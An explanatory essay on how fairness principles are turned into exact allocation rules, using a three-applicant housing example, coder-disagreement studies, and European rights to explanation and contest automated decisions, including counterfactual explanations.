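# How affected people can challenge the way a fairness principle was encoded

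## What it is to encode a fairness principle

Public bodies often have fewer homes, school places or donor organs than there are people who need them, and they usually say in ordinary words how they mean to share out what they have. A typical example is "Homes go to those in greatest need". This is a fairness principle, a statement of how a good or a burden should be distributed among people. A housing officer with one vacant home and three applicants cannot choose between them using this principle alone. The officer needs an allocation rule, which is a procedure for turning facts about people into a ranking or a decision, exact enough for a clerk or a computer to carry out.

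An encoding of a fairness principle is an allocation rule that someone offers as the exact version of that principle. "Encoding" also means the work of producing such a rule. Most of that work consists of encoding choices, which are the decisions that the principle leaves open and the rule must settle. Someone always makes these choices, and it may be a legislature, an expert committee, or a programmer who fills a gap in the instructions with whatever seems sensible.

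### Three applicants for one home

Suppose a council has one vacant home. Each applicant's file lists an officer's grade, from 0 to 10, for the severity of their housing problem, the number of years they have waited, and the number of people the problem affects.

| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 9 | 6 | 7 | |
| Years waiting | 1 | 5 | 2 | |
| People affected | 1 | 2 | 4 | |
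| Rule 1: severity alone | 9 | 6 | 7 | A, C, B |
| Rule 2: severity plus years | 10 | 11 | 9 | B, A, C |
| Rule 3: severity times people | 9 | 12 | 28 | C, B, A |

All three rules are defensible encodings, meaning that an informed person who accepts the principle could give reasons for any of them, even if others support a different one. Ranking by severity gives the home to the person in the worst state today. Taking years into account recognizes that five years of a fairly bad problem can amount to more need than one year of a very bad one. Multiplying by the number of people measures how much hardship a single home would relieve. Averaging the three rankings would only produce a tie, because each applicant comes first once, second once and last once.

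### What the rule has to settle

The encoder first picks a measure, a recorded fact that stands in for "need", because a form cannot show need directly. The measure of severity might be a doctor's grade, the number of people per bedroom or the number of nights spent outdoors. Waiting time might run from the date of application or from the date the trouble began, and the choice matters a good deal to people who did not know they could apply.

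The formula combines the measures, and adding them lets a long wait make up for a milder problem. Multiplying severity by people assumes that everyone in the household suffers to the same degree, which may not be true of a family with one sick child. If the council multiplied severity by years, an applicant who joined the list today would score zero, however desperate their situation.

Rule 2 also contains a weight, though nobody wrote one down: a year of waiting counts for exactly as much as one grade of severity. Let *w* be the number of severity points a year is worth. The scores are then 9 + *w* for A, 6 + 5*w* for B and 7 + 2*w* for C. A leads as long as *w* is below 0.75, B leads above that, and C does not lead at any value. So B has a good reason to argue about the weight, while C would be wasting effort on it and should argue for counting household size. Units can change a weight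 without anyone noticing. If a clerk records waiting in months and leaves the formula alone, the scores become 21, 66 and 31, and A drops from second place to last. (A formula that multiplied severity by waiting time would not have this problem, since the switch to months would multiply every score by 12.)

A threshold determines who is ranked. If the council considers only applicants with a severity of 7 or more, one officer's grade excludes B before scoring starts, and five years of waiting count for nothing. A then gets the home under the rule that would otherwise have given it to B.

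Order of processing is easy to overlook because it can change the result without changing any score. Say the council ranks by severity alone and has two homes, a large one that fits anybody and a small one that fits at most two people. If the clerk fills the large home first, it goes to A. C is next in the ranking, but C's household of four cannot fit in the small home, so B gets it and C stays homeless. If the clerk fills the small home first, A takes it, C gets the large one, and B stays homeless.

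The last of these choices is the tie-break. If A had waited two years, A and B would both score 11 under Rule 2. Breaking the tie by severity favours A, breaking it by waiting time favours B, and drawing lots favours neither.

Gaps like these occur even in statutes, which are drafted far more carefully than a one-line principle. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) examines the Italian electoral law against data from the 2022 general election and finds that the text does not determine which counting procedure authorities should use. The choice of reading changes how seats are allocated in the proportional part of parliament, and the study traces every affected seat to a named person. It also describes an earlier case from New South Wales, where ballots transfer from candidate to candidate over successive counts. The legislation was ambiguous about which transfer was the "last" one when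 several candidates won at the same count. The official specification gave one procedure in prose and another in pseudocode. The certified software followed the defective reading, which changed the result of a council election.

### Different people, one text

Researchers now doubt the traditional view that putting law into code is close to literal translation, according to *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024). Two experiments, one with programmers and one with legally trained coders, show why.

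The speed limit seems to leave nothing open to interpretation. For their 2013 study, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to write software that would detect speed limit violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the West Point military academy and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They worked from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer records of a commute and a separate file of speed limits. The researchers split them into three groups with different instructions, and told one group to implement "the letter of the law". The researchers also prepared a written specification, had a computer scientist and an attorney review it for accuracy, and gave a spoken briefing to clarify its requirements.

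The drive lasted an hour, and the programmers did not collaborate. *Strict-ish liability*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The researchers later wrote that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets on such a trip.

Much of this depends on what counts as one offence. A police officer with a speed gun catches a driver once, but a sensor produces a stream of readings, so the programmer has to decide whether ten readings in a row above the limit are ten offences or one, and whether a longer spell should count as a worse offence. The programmer also has to decide how much speeding to tolerate. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes a split between enforcing every violation and following the intent of the law by letting small ones pass. There was a case for leniency,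 because on hilly stretches the car went over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it. In the terms of the housing example, the programmers were choosing a measure, a formula and a threshold.

Some of the spread in the results comes from the experiment's design, because the groups had different instructions and the coders were students without legal training. A panel of traffic lawyers might have agreed more closely. But legal training would not settle what counts as one offence, because legislators wrote speed laws with human enforcement in mind and had no need to define it. Coders would probably disagree more about "greatest need" than about "55 miles per hour", though this experiment did not test that. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own software, all said no except one, who would do so if she could write in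 a secret exception for herself.

The study's advice was to write a specification and test the software rigorously. Robohub reports that the presenters also warned against outsourcing the coding to third parties, because small details can require a decision from someone with rule-making authority. People with that authority already make these decisions less often than they should. Harry Surden, who moderated the session, pointed out that tax preparation software contains many such judgments, which the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

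*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which three legally trained research assistants, who already worked together on a coding project, spent two weeks in late 2020 putting sections of the Australian Copyright Act into a logic-based programming language. In this language, a coder defines terms (for instance, that a use is "for the purpose of research or study") and then connects them in if–then rules. In the first week, the three worked separately on the exceptions for fair dealing. In the second week, they agreed on key terms in a two-hour meeting, then separately coded different sections. The researchers measured similarity for each pair of coders by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number each had written. They did this for the files as submitted and again after a clean-up of spelling, tenses, filler words and broken rule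 structures.

| Average similarity between coders | Terms, as submitted | Terms, cleaned | Rules, as submitted | Rules, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, no agreed terms | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| Week 2, agreed terms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |

The 0% overstates the disagreement, because these figures compare text and two different texts can do the same job. For a provision that excludes computer programs, one coder wrote a single rule with a "not" in it, and another wrote a general rule, an exception and a line giving the exception priority. Both versions are sound. Other differences were in how much detail the coders used. One participant covered research and study with a single term, where another used eight. The clean-up alone raised shared terms from about 4% to about 40%, so a large part of the first week's disagreement came from naming.

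Considerable differences remained after the meeting and the clean-up, when the coders shared some 85% of their terms but well under half of their rules. They had mostly agreed on the vocabulary but not on how to combine it, which is roughly the position of a council that has agreed to measure severity, years and people but has yet to choose a formula. Witt and colleagues acknowledge several limits: they had only three participants, the two weeks covered different provisions, there is no gold standard for judging an encoding, and in Australia the courts have the final say on what a statute means. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025), a later paper involving one of the same researchers, proposes a method for the coding process itself and observes that turning text into rules implicitly involves explaining the text. If coders wrote that explanation down, people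 who disagreed with the result could challenge the reasoning behind it.

### Language models as encoders

More recent work gives the job to language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a March 2025 report from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, documents four experiments on the eligibility rules for two large US programmes, SNAP (help with buying food) and Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes). The experimenters asked the models about specific policies and had them summarise policy in a machine-readable format. They also tried to improve the models' output by training them further or letting them look up documents.

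Any such test needs a standard of correctness. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) uses hand-made decision models of Dutch planning law, which citizens and businesses already use every day. It compares the structure of the language models' versions with that of the hand-made ones, then runs both to see whether they reach the same outcomes. Comparing outcomes is better than comparing text, but it still treats one encoding as the right answer. If the council's official rule had been Rule 2, a language model that produced Rule 3 would fail this kind of test, even though Rule 3 is equally defensible.

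Tax law suits such tests better, because a tax bill has an amount to check. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) reports that larger models were much better at translating both statutes and cases without a hand-made version to work from. OpenAI's o3, which newer systems have since overtaken, did better in that setting than in any other. Models may also make fewer slips than people. In *Experimental diffusion reveals structural simplification of emerging social norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) had human annotators and a language model turn players' messages about a coordination game into programs. One annotator, coding a simple turn-taking norm, forgot to make the assignments depend on the round number, so the program predicted the players' behaviour badly. Yu and Thompson found no errors of this type in the model-written programs. Fewer slips do not settle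 how much weight to put on a year of waiting, though, and a model that receives only the principle will choose a weight anyway.

### Three kinds of complaint

A contestant here is anyone who objects to a decision or a rule, whether they are affected themselves or act for someone who is. If the council uses severity plus years, a contestant might make any of three complaints, which call for different remedies.

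One possible problem is that the facts are wrong. B's file shows three years of waiting instead of five, so B's score falls from 11 to 9 and the home goes to A. Correcting the file fixes this without changing the rule.

Another complaint is that the council misapplied its rule. The file is accurate, but the software adds the number of people where it should add the years. The scores come out as 10, 8 and 11, and C gets the home. The remedy is to apply the rule correctly. Because software repeats an error each time it runs, one person with this complaint may have found an error in everybody's result. Australia's "robodebt" system is the standard cautionary example. Legal errors in its code led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts and, as Witt and colleagues note, led to a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

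The remaining complaint is that the rule encodes the principle badly. C accepts that the file and the arithmetic are correct, but objects that the rule gives four people in bad housing no more weight than one. Correcting C's record won't help. The rule would have to change, which would also move A and B, who may have good reasons for preferring the present one. A request for an exception is also a complaint of this kind if the rule has no room for it. For example, a driver who speeds to hospital with a dying passenger disputes neither the speed reading nor the limit, but asks for an exception.

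In practice, telling misapplication from bad encoding depends on what the authority has published. To show that software departs from the rule, a contestant needs a statement of the rule apart from the software. If the council has published only "greatest need" and the code is the one exact version, C can compare the code only with the principle, and cannot tell from outside whether a result reflects a programmer's slip or a policy. The OECD's Rules as Code programme, which *One Vote, Several Parliaments* discusses, recommends that governments publish an official machine-readable version of their rules so that implementers need not each interpret the text themselves. This would make slips much easier to prove, but the official version would not necessarily be the best encoding.

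*When logic lays down the law* (2018) considers going further and making the algorithm itself the law, with no authoritative text behind it. It argues that any plea against an application of the law would then have to be a plea against the law itself. This is slightly overstated, because B could still complain that the file has the wrong number of years. But complaints of misapplication would mostly disappear, since whatever the code did would be the rule. Anyone with correct facts and a bad result would have to ask for a change in the law, and would have to read code to find out what the law was.

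## Contesting, appealing, explaining and recourse: what each can change

Suppose the council ranks the three applicants by severity plus years, gives the home to B and turns C down. C could ask how the council reached its decision, ask someone to review it, ask how to do better next time, or argue that the rule should count the four people in C's household. Researchers and lawyers have separate terms for these actions, but they disagree about what some of the terms cover.

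An appeal is a request to review one decision that an authority has made about one person. The reviewer normally applies the same rule again, so an appeal can correct factual errors or a misapplied rule but not a bad encoding.

### Explanation, justification and recourse

C can learn from an explanation that B got the home because B scored 11 and C scored 9. C may understand this and still think the rule is unfair. Schmude et al. (2025) describe explainability as a way to improve people's understanding of a system, and contestability as what allows them to challenge its decisions.

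A justification gives reasons for accepting the result. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) treats it as separate from explanation. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguish them by whether the reasons appeal to a norm. The two scores cannot justify the decision to C, because they come from the rule that C disputes. The council would have to say why a year of waiting is as good a sign of "greatest need" as a grade of severity.

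C needs this second kind of answer to argue about the rule. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) likewise write in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contestation requires transparency of the rationale as well as the system. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further, arguing that an algorithm's ability to show why its decision is correct does more for contestability than access to its inner workings. In the housing case, though, the council could defend its rule but could not show that it was the only correct one. C would also still need to see the formula, at least to find out that it ignores household size.

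Recourse is what a person can do to get a different result next time under the same rule. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. The person must be able to act on the advice, so telling an applicant to be three years younger does not count. Recourse also assumes that the applicant accepts the decision as sound and tries to meet its terms. Huang and Grote add that institutions can use such advice to steer people's behaviour.

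C has almost no recourse. When the score is severity plus years waited, C's score rises only if C waits or the housing problem gets worse. Waiting will not move C past A, who is one point ahead and also gains a point every year.

### Narrow and broad contestability

Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. It concerns one past decision about one layperson, who may have expert help. "Revoked" here includes remedies such as correction, reconsideration and running the procedure again. The information need not explain the decision. For example, a figure for how uncertain the model was about an applicant could help that person make a case.

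The information must be compelling, and Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. They adopt the lower threshold, so an applicant need only show a serious possibility of error. An applicant can easily meet that threshold but not the higher one, which depends on the standard of review, meaning how wrong a decision or rule must be before a reviewer may overturn it.

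Kars Alfrink and colleagues want systems to be open to human intervention throughout their life, including during design. On their view, C could contest the formula before the council had ranked anybody. Huang and Grote reject this account as too wide. Much of the disagreement is between disciplines. According to *From Stem to Stern* (2024), legal scholars have proposed a right to contest that protects individuals, while researchers in human–computer interaction try to build contestability into the system.

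Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual legal right modelled on due process, alongside regulation of whole systems. They set out four types of right and study four existing schemes: the right to contest automated decisions in the EU's data protection law, the US procedure for taking down material that infringes copyright, the US procedure for disputing credit card charges, and Europe's "right to be forgotten". Such schemes differ in how precisely the law specifies the procedure, and in whether it also defines what makes a decision wrong. All four schemes start from something specific, such as one charge or one piece of online material. If a council adopted any of them, C would still have no way to argue for counting household size. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several versions of a group right to contest AI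 systems, which would come closer to what C needs.

Most organisations that describe contestability in their own words describe an appeal. In 2019 the Australian government consulted on eight voluntary principles for AI, including contestability, which it described as an efficient process for challenging "the use or output of the algorithm". In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed the 65 of 116 published submissions that used words such as "contest", "appeal" or "redress". There was no consensus on whether contestability is valuable in itself or only as a means to fairness and accountability. But most submitters pictured it as something that happens after a decision, and they mostly proposed processes that already exist for human decisions, such as internal review, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts.

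Some submitters went further and asked for a right to challenge an algorithm's design, including its training data and decision rules. Several pointed out that individuals would struggle to do this with a complex or secret system, and Deakin University thought such challenges might require new institutions. Victoria's information commissioner wanted to let people object if an algorithm might affect them in the future. Most of the 65 submissions came from academics and companies, and Lyons and colleagues warn that the sample does not represent the public, least of all the people whom these systems affect most. The preference for appeals may therefore reflect the views of the organisations that would run the process more than those of applicants like C.

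Appeals can overturn individual decisions without changing the system that made them, as happened with Australia's robodebt system. Its letters pressed welfare recipients to prove that they did not owe money, although the law required the government to prove that they did. Lyons and colleagues recount that a tribunal overturned some of these debts because of systemic problems, but the government kept using the system. It conceded that the system was unlawful only after a class action began. Until then, successful appeals helped the people who brought them, but many people never appealed. Lyons and colleagues also cite a finding by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that governments have used the existence of appeals to argue against wider reform.

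### Whether the rule is a matter for experts

Huang and Grote have a serious reason for keeping the definition narrow. A model's reliability depends on its record over many cases, and most applicants lack the statistical, computational and methodological training to judge that record. They therefore propose a division of labour, much like the one people depend on when they rely on science. Experts produce the evidence through documentation, validation, audits and monitoring, and the public is entitled to assurance that this evidence exists and meets proper standards.

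The division also determines who has to prove what. A person who contests a decision has to find the error in it, whereas developers and authorities have to show that the model is reliable. If contesting the whole model were the main safeguard, people who had just been refused a home would have to audit it. An Australian submission from a KPMG forum similarly argued that the onus should not rest solely with victims.

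The argument works well for reliability, because a statistician can check whether two housing officers would give the same flat the same grade, and few applicants could. But the council also had to decide how many points a year of waiting is worth. Statistics cannot settle that, because how much a long wait should count against a worse problem today is partly a value judgement, and a professor of statistics has no more authority to make it than A, B or C.

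Expertise still narrows the choice. Huang and Grote's examples include health costs, which may be a poor measure of health needs, and a school's past results, which are not the best predictor of one pupil's grades. Research can expose measures like these, and it might also show that one officer grades damp more harshly than another. Even then, the council could be left with three rules that all measure what they are meant to measure but each put a different person first.

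Huang and Grote concede much of this. Their division of labour concerns what they call epistemic justification, which is about reliability. They treat moral justification separately, and it includes fairness, legitimacy and the choice of measure. They also say that public institutions should set out the normative rules behind a model so that citizens can judge those rules by common principles. C could then read the council's case for severity plus years, but would have nowhere to take a disagreement with it, because the narrow definition covers only the decision about C.

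A defender of the narrow view could answer that one disappointed applicant should not be able to rewrite a rule that affects everybody, and that elected councillors or a public consultation should settle such matters. That is a good argument against setting weights in individual appeals. Anyone who makes it also concedes that people need some way to raise the objection, and having one matters more than whether it is called "contestability".

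### Three questions for any channel

Three questions help to establish whether a given channel can change a rule:

1. May a contestant object to the encoding here, or only to the result?
2. Can the contestant learn enough to object?
3. Can whoever hears the objection change the rule?

These questions are a working test for comparing explanations, appeals, design processes, public comment and litigation on the same terms. The test is not established in the literature. If the answer to any question is no, the rule usually stays as it was.

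Suppose the council's letters give each applicant their own score, and unsuccessful applicants can ask a senior officer for a review. The officer can correct a file and rerun the calculation, but they cannot change the formula.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the rule | A year of waiting counts for too much | Content with it | Household size should count |
| May they object to it here? | No, only to the result | No, B has no refusal to review | No, only to the result |
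| Can they learn enough? | Not from A's own score | Not unless the council tells B of a proposed change | Only if the council lists its measures |
| Can the officer change it? | No | No | No |

A needs the most information. A cannot tell from a score of 10 that the weight on waiting decided the result. With the formula and B's figures, A could work out that a smaller weight would have reversed it. Sharing those figures may be awkward, since neighbours could easily recognise B from them even without a name. C can see from a list of the measures used that one is missing, but would need the other applicants' figures to show that including it would have changed the result.

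B is the easiest applicant to overlook, because B got the home and has nothing to appeal. But B will lose it if either of the others persuades the council to change the rule and rerun the ranking, and a review between one applicant and one officer gives B no obvious chance to speak.

The answers improve if A and C can take their objections to the housing committee that wrote the rule, because the committee can hear arguments about the weight, change it, and consult B. The answer to the second question would still depend on what the council publishes.

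### What people contest in practice

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 real disputes, on subjects from exam grades to data centres. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and got 296 results. To qualify, a dispute needed identifiable people making a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, which ruled out scholarly critiques and general online discussion. After applying their criteria to the database results, adding cases from two earlier academic studies and news coverage, and removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They stopped collecting cases when new ones added nothing to their categories. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The coders disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first had missed some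 evidence.

The disputes fell into five categories. Some were about a system's outputs, such as a false facial recognition match that led to the arrest of a pregnant woman in Detroit. Others were about its design, which includes encoding choices such as the Dutch tax authority's treatment of foreign nationality as a risk factor in its childcare benefits algorithm. People also objected to using a system in a particular setting at all, to institutional practices such as secrecy or weak oversight, and to the infrastructure behind AI, mainly data centres.

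Pi and colleagues find that disputes often begin with a concrete harm, such as an unfair decision, and typically widen to its causes, including the design of the system. Their examples are two American cases, from Arkansas and Idaho, that began with cuts to individuals' care. Their table of cases gives the claim moderate support. Of the 15 disputes it lists as about outputs, 7 are also about design and another 5 also involve institutional practice or the setting. The table does not show which issue came first, and the coding is fairly loose. For example, the 2020 dispute over England's A-level grading algorithm is listed under design and setting but not outputs, although students were protesting about their own grades.

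If the pattern holds, people may discover that they object to how the principle was encoded only by disputing their own result. They might learn what the rule is through an appeal, even if the appeal cannot change it.

The organisations on the other side mostly pushed back, in six ways.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday, which sells hiring software, said that its clients make the hiring decisions |
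| Denying or playing down harm | An executive of an eating disorder charity accused a user of making up complaints about its chatbot |
| Restricting who can complain, or where | São Paulo argued that data protection law did not cover facial recognition on its metro |
| Defending the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the A-level grading system "robust" |
| Keeping the workings secret | Houston's school district said that the formula behind its teacher ratings was proprietary |
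| Conceding a little, or late | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse staff and carried on monitoring them |

Several of these make the answer to one of the three questions "no". An organisation that restricts where people can complain prevents the objection from being heard, and one that claims trade secrecy prevents the contestant from learning enough to object. Concessions can be harder to recognise as resistance. Arkansas, for example, made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting changes to the algorithm, which gave those people what they needed but left everyone else under the same rule.

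Pi and colleagues sort the outcomes into four levels: relief for individuals, repair or abandonment of the system, wider reform of policy or practice, and little or no change. One level does not reliably lead to the next. Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted minors' access before any of the families suing it had won a case, whereas people challenging robodebt won cases before the system changed. Change came quickly when the harm was immediate, the responsible institution was obvious and an alternative was easy to adopt. The British government withdrew the A-level grades within days because it could use teachers' assessments instead. By contrast, Idaho agreed in a 2017 settlement to replace its budget tool and had still not fully done so by 2026.

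The algorithm was abandoned in 16 of the 43 disputes in the table of cases, but this share doesn't indicate a typical contestant's chances. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, which they acknowledge favour high-profile disputes. The table would not include someone who wrote to the council, got a standard reply and gave up, or an organisation that quietly fixed its formula after a complaint. Some cases came from earlier studies, including research on institutions' decisions to discontinue algorithms, which probably raises the share of abandonments.

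Abandoning a rule is not necessarily an improvement either. In 2023, New Zealand's health service faced a backlash from critics who called its surgery waiting-list score discriminatory because it ranked patients partly by ethnicity, to correct for existing inequities. A review found the score ethically justifiable, but in August 2024 the service announced it would return to its earlier waiting-list systems, saying that clinical need should come first. Pi and colleagues code this as abandonment, as they do the A-level case, but that category covers both removing a bad rule and replacing one defensible encoding with another.

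## Rights to explanation and what they reveal about a scoring rule

The law partly determines how much C can find out about the council's formula. Several European laws now give people a right to some explanation of an automated decision, but "explanation" can mean four different disclosures, each of which helps with a different complaint. The examples below assume that the council ranks by severity plus years.

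| What the council discloses | Example | What C can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The factors behind one result | C's severity was 7 and C had waited two years | Check the file |
| The full rule with its weights | One point per grade and one per year, and the highest total wins | Check the arithmetic and see that household size is missing |
| The reasons for choosing that rule | A long wait is a hardship in itself | Dispute the reasons |
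| The results under alternatives | Under severity times people, C would have come first | Show that the choice of rule decided the result |

A council can make any of these disclosures without the others. It could print its formula on every letter without explaining the reason for it, or publish a paper on the hardship of long waits without stating the weight it gives to waiting time.

### What data protection law requires

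Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes them necessary, legislation authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person bring in a human, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 leaves the safeguards for decisions authorised by legislation to that legislation. Councils usually allocate homes under a statute, so C's right to contest would depend on the safeguards in that statute. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions, whatever their legal basis.

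In its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a score counts as a decision in its own right when a third party "draws strongly" on it. This narrowed a gap left by the word "solely", which had seemed to exclude cases where one company calculates a credit score and another decides whether to lend. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the ruling left open how much the person may learn. The council could still claim that its ranking is not solely automated, because an officer who visits a home and grades the damp is doing part of the deciding.

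The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what a person may learn about how they were scored. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed the rest was a trade secret. Yet the score it sent her suggested very good credit.

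A Vienna court, which had to enforce an earlier order against the agency, asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to give her a list of scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answers. This would have given CK the full rule and a sample of its results.

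The CJEU required less, holding that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, because they could not otherwise make proper use of their right to contest the decision. An organisation cannot meet this duty with a complex formula or a description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. Nor must it necessarily disclose the full algorithm. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

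The CJEU held that an organisation claiming trade secrecy, or the privacy of other people in its data, must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much to disclose. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

"Severity plus years" is short and simple, so the council could comply by stating it. But it might also comply by telling C that a severity of 10 would have been enough to get the home. C would then not know how much weight waiting time carried, or that household size was left out. The ruling is even less help to C in learning the council's reasons. The "principles" it refers to are those by which a system processes data, and under the official guidelines it cites, organisations should convey the rationale for a decision or the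 criteria behind it, so a council that gives the criteria can leave out the rationale.

### The AI Act after the Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk AI system, not the one that built it. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, they can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This covers the factors behind one result, but the wording does not mention weights, reasons or alternatives.

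Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postpones three sections of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Omnibus does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply on 2 August, so Article 86 formally applies now.

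The Omnibus does not settle whether Article 86 has any practical effect before December 2027. The right covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the sections postponed until then. A council could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to in the meantime. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the high-risk uses, and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

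If an organisation puts a high-risk system into service before the postponed sections apply, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A rule as simple as severity plus years may not be covered at all, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

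### Laws that reach the weights

France's code on relations between the public and the administration goes further. It covers individual administrative decisions based on an algorithm, even if an official makes the final decision. On request, the authority must tell the person which data it used and where they came from, how much the algorithm contributed to the decision and what operations it performed. It must also disclose the parameters and, where applicable, their weights as applied to that person's case. Secrets protected by law are exempt. A council under this code would have to tell C that each year of waiting added one point, and C could see that no parameter covered household size.

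The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 applies to people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Platforms must tell them the main parameters of automated decisions and the relative importance of each, including how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the outcome. Workers' representatives also receive this information, so a union can examine a rule before it leads to a bad decision. But "relative importance" is vaguer than a numerical weight, and a platform might comply by saying only that customer ratings matter more than speed. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and until a state does, its workers mostly depend on the GDPR and existing national law.

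| Law | Factors behind one result | Full rule with weights | Reasons for the rule | Results under alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | Partly | Not clearly | For different personal data, but not for a different rule |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | No | No | No |
| French code | Yes | Yes, as applied to the person | No | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Main parameters and relative importance | No | No |

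### A counterfactual explanation of B's result

The CJEU suggested telling CK how different data would have changed her result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the council ranks by severity alone, A gets the home with a severity score of 9, and B wants to know why. A program could produce the explanation in four steps.

1. It starts from B's file, which shows a severity of 6, five years of waiting and two people, and from the result, which is no home.
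2. It needs a list of facts that may change and a way to measure the size of a change. Here one grade, one year and one person each count as one step.
3. It changes the facts until the result flips. At a severity of 9, B ties with A and the tie-break decides. At 10, B wins outright.
4. It reports the smallest change that is sure to work: with a severity of 10 instead of 6, B would have got the home.

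No number of extra years or people would change the result, so the explanation leaves them out. B learns that severity mattered but not that it was the only factor that did, and may go on believing that five years of waiting helped. Telling B that even twenty years would have made no difference would be just as true and much more useful, but a search for the smallest successful change never produces that statement.

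The second step is harder when the rule uses more than one measure. If the council ranked by severity plus years, someone would have to decide whether a grade is a bigger change than a year, which is close to what A and B disagree about. The answer also depends on who else is competing. B needs a 10 only because A has a 9. If A withdrew, an 8 would be enough to beat C.

### Which errors counterfactuals expose

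Counterfactuals are most useful to someone challenging a decision when it depended on something that should not have counted. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. If a better test score would have got him an interview, he has the start of a discrimination case. He would still have to show that his illness lowered the score and had little bearing on the work. Someone who learned that they would have got an interview if they had been white would have much less left to prove.

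However, several counterfactuals are usually true at once. More work experience might also have got Behm an interview, and an employer would much rather tell him that. Requiring organisations to supply every relevant counterfactual is impractical, because someone would have to test changes to characteristics both singly and in combination. Huang and Grote point out that a rejected candidate might have succeeded as a white man, even though changing only race or only sex would have made no difference. With three suspect characteristics there are 7 possible changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

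Counterfactuals are less useful when a generally accurate model is wrong about an unusual person. In one of Huang and Grote's invented cases, a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient, and the explanation is that it would not have predicted this if he ate meat. This is reasonable for most vegans, whose diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, and patients with that condition tend to have too much iron. The explanation helps him only if he knows that he has the condition and how both it and a vegan diet tend to affect iron levels.

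Counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to reveal errors in the data. A bank might refuse a mortgage because it has an outdated figure for the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her that a ratio below a certain level would have been enough, and her actual ratio was already below it, she would notice the error. But nothing ensures that she receives that counterfactual, and the bank could just show her the file.

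Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a case worker's help. B could ask about twenty years of waiting and discover what the standard explanation omits. Because people choose the questions, the organisation also cannot pick only the answers that suit it. The case worker matters because people do not always know what to ask. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised it was relevant to a personality test.

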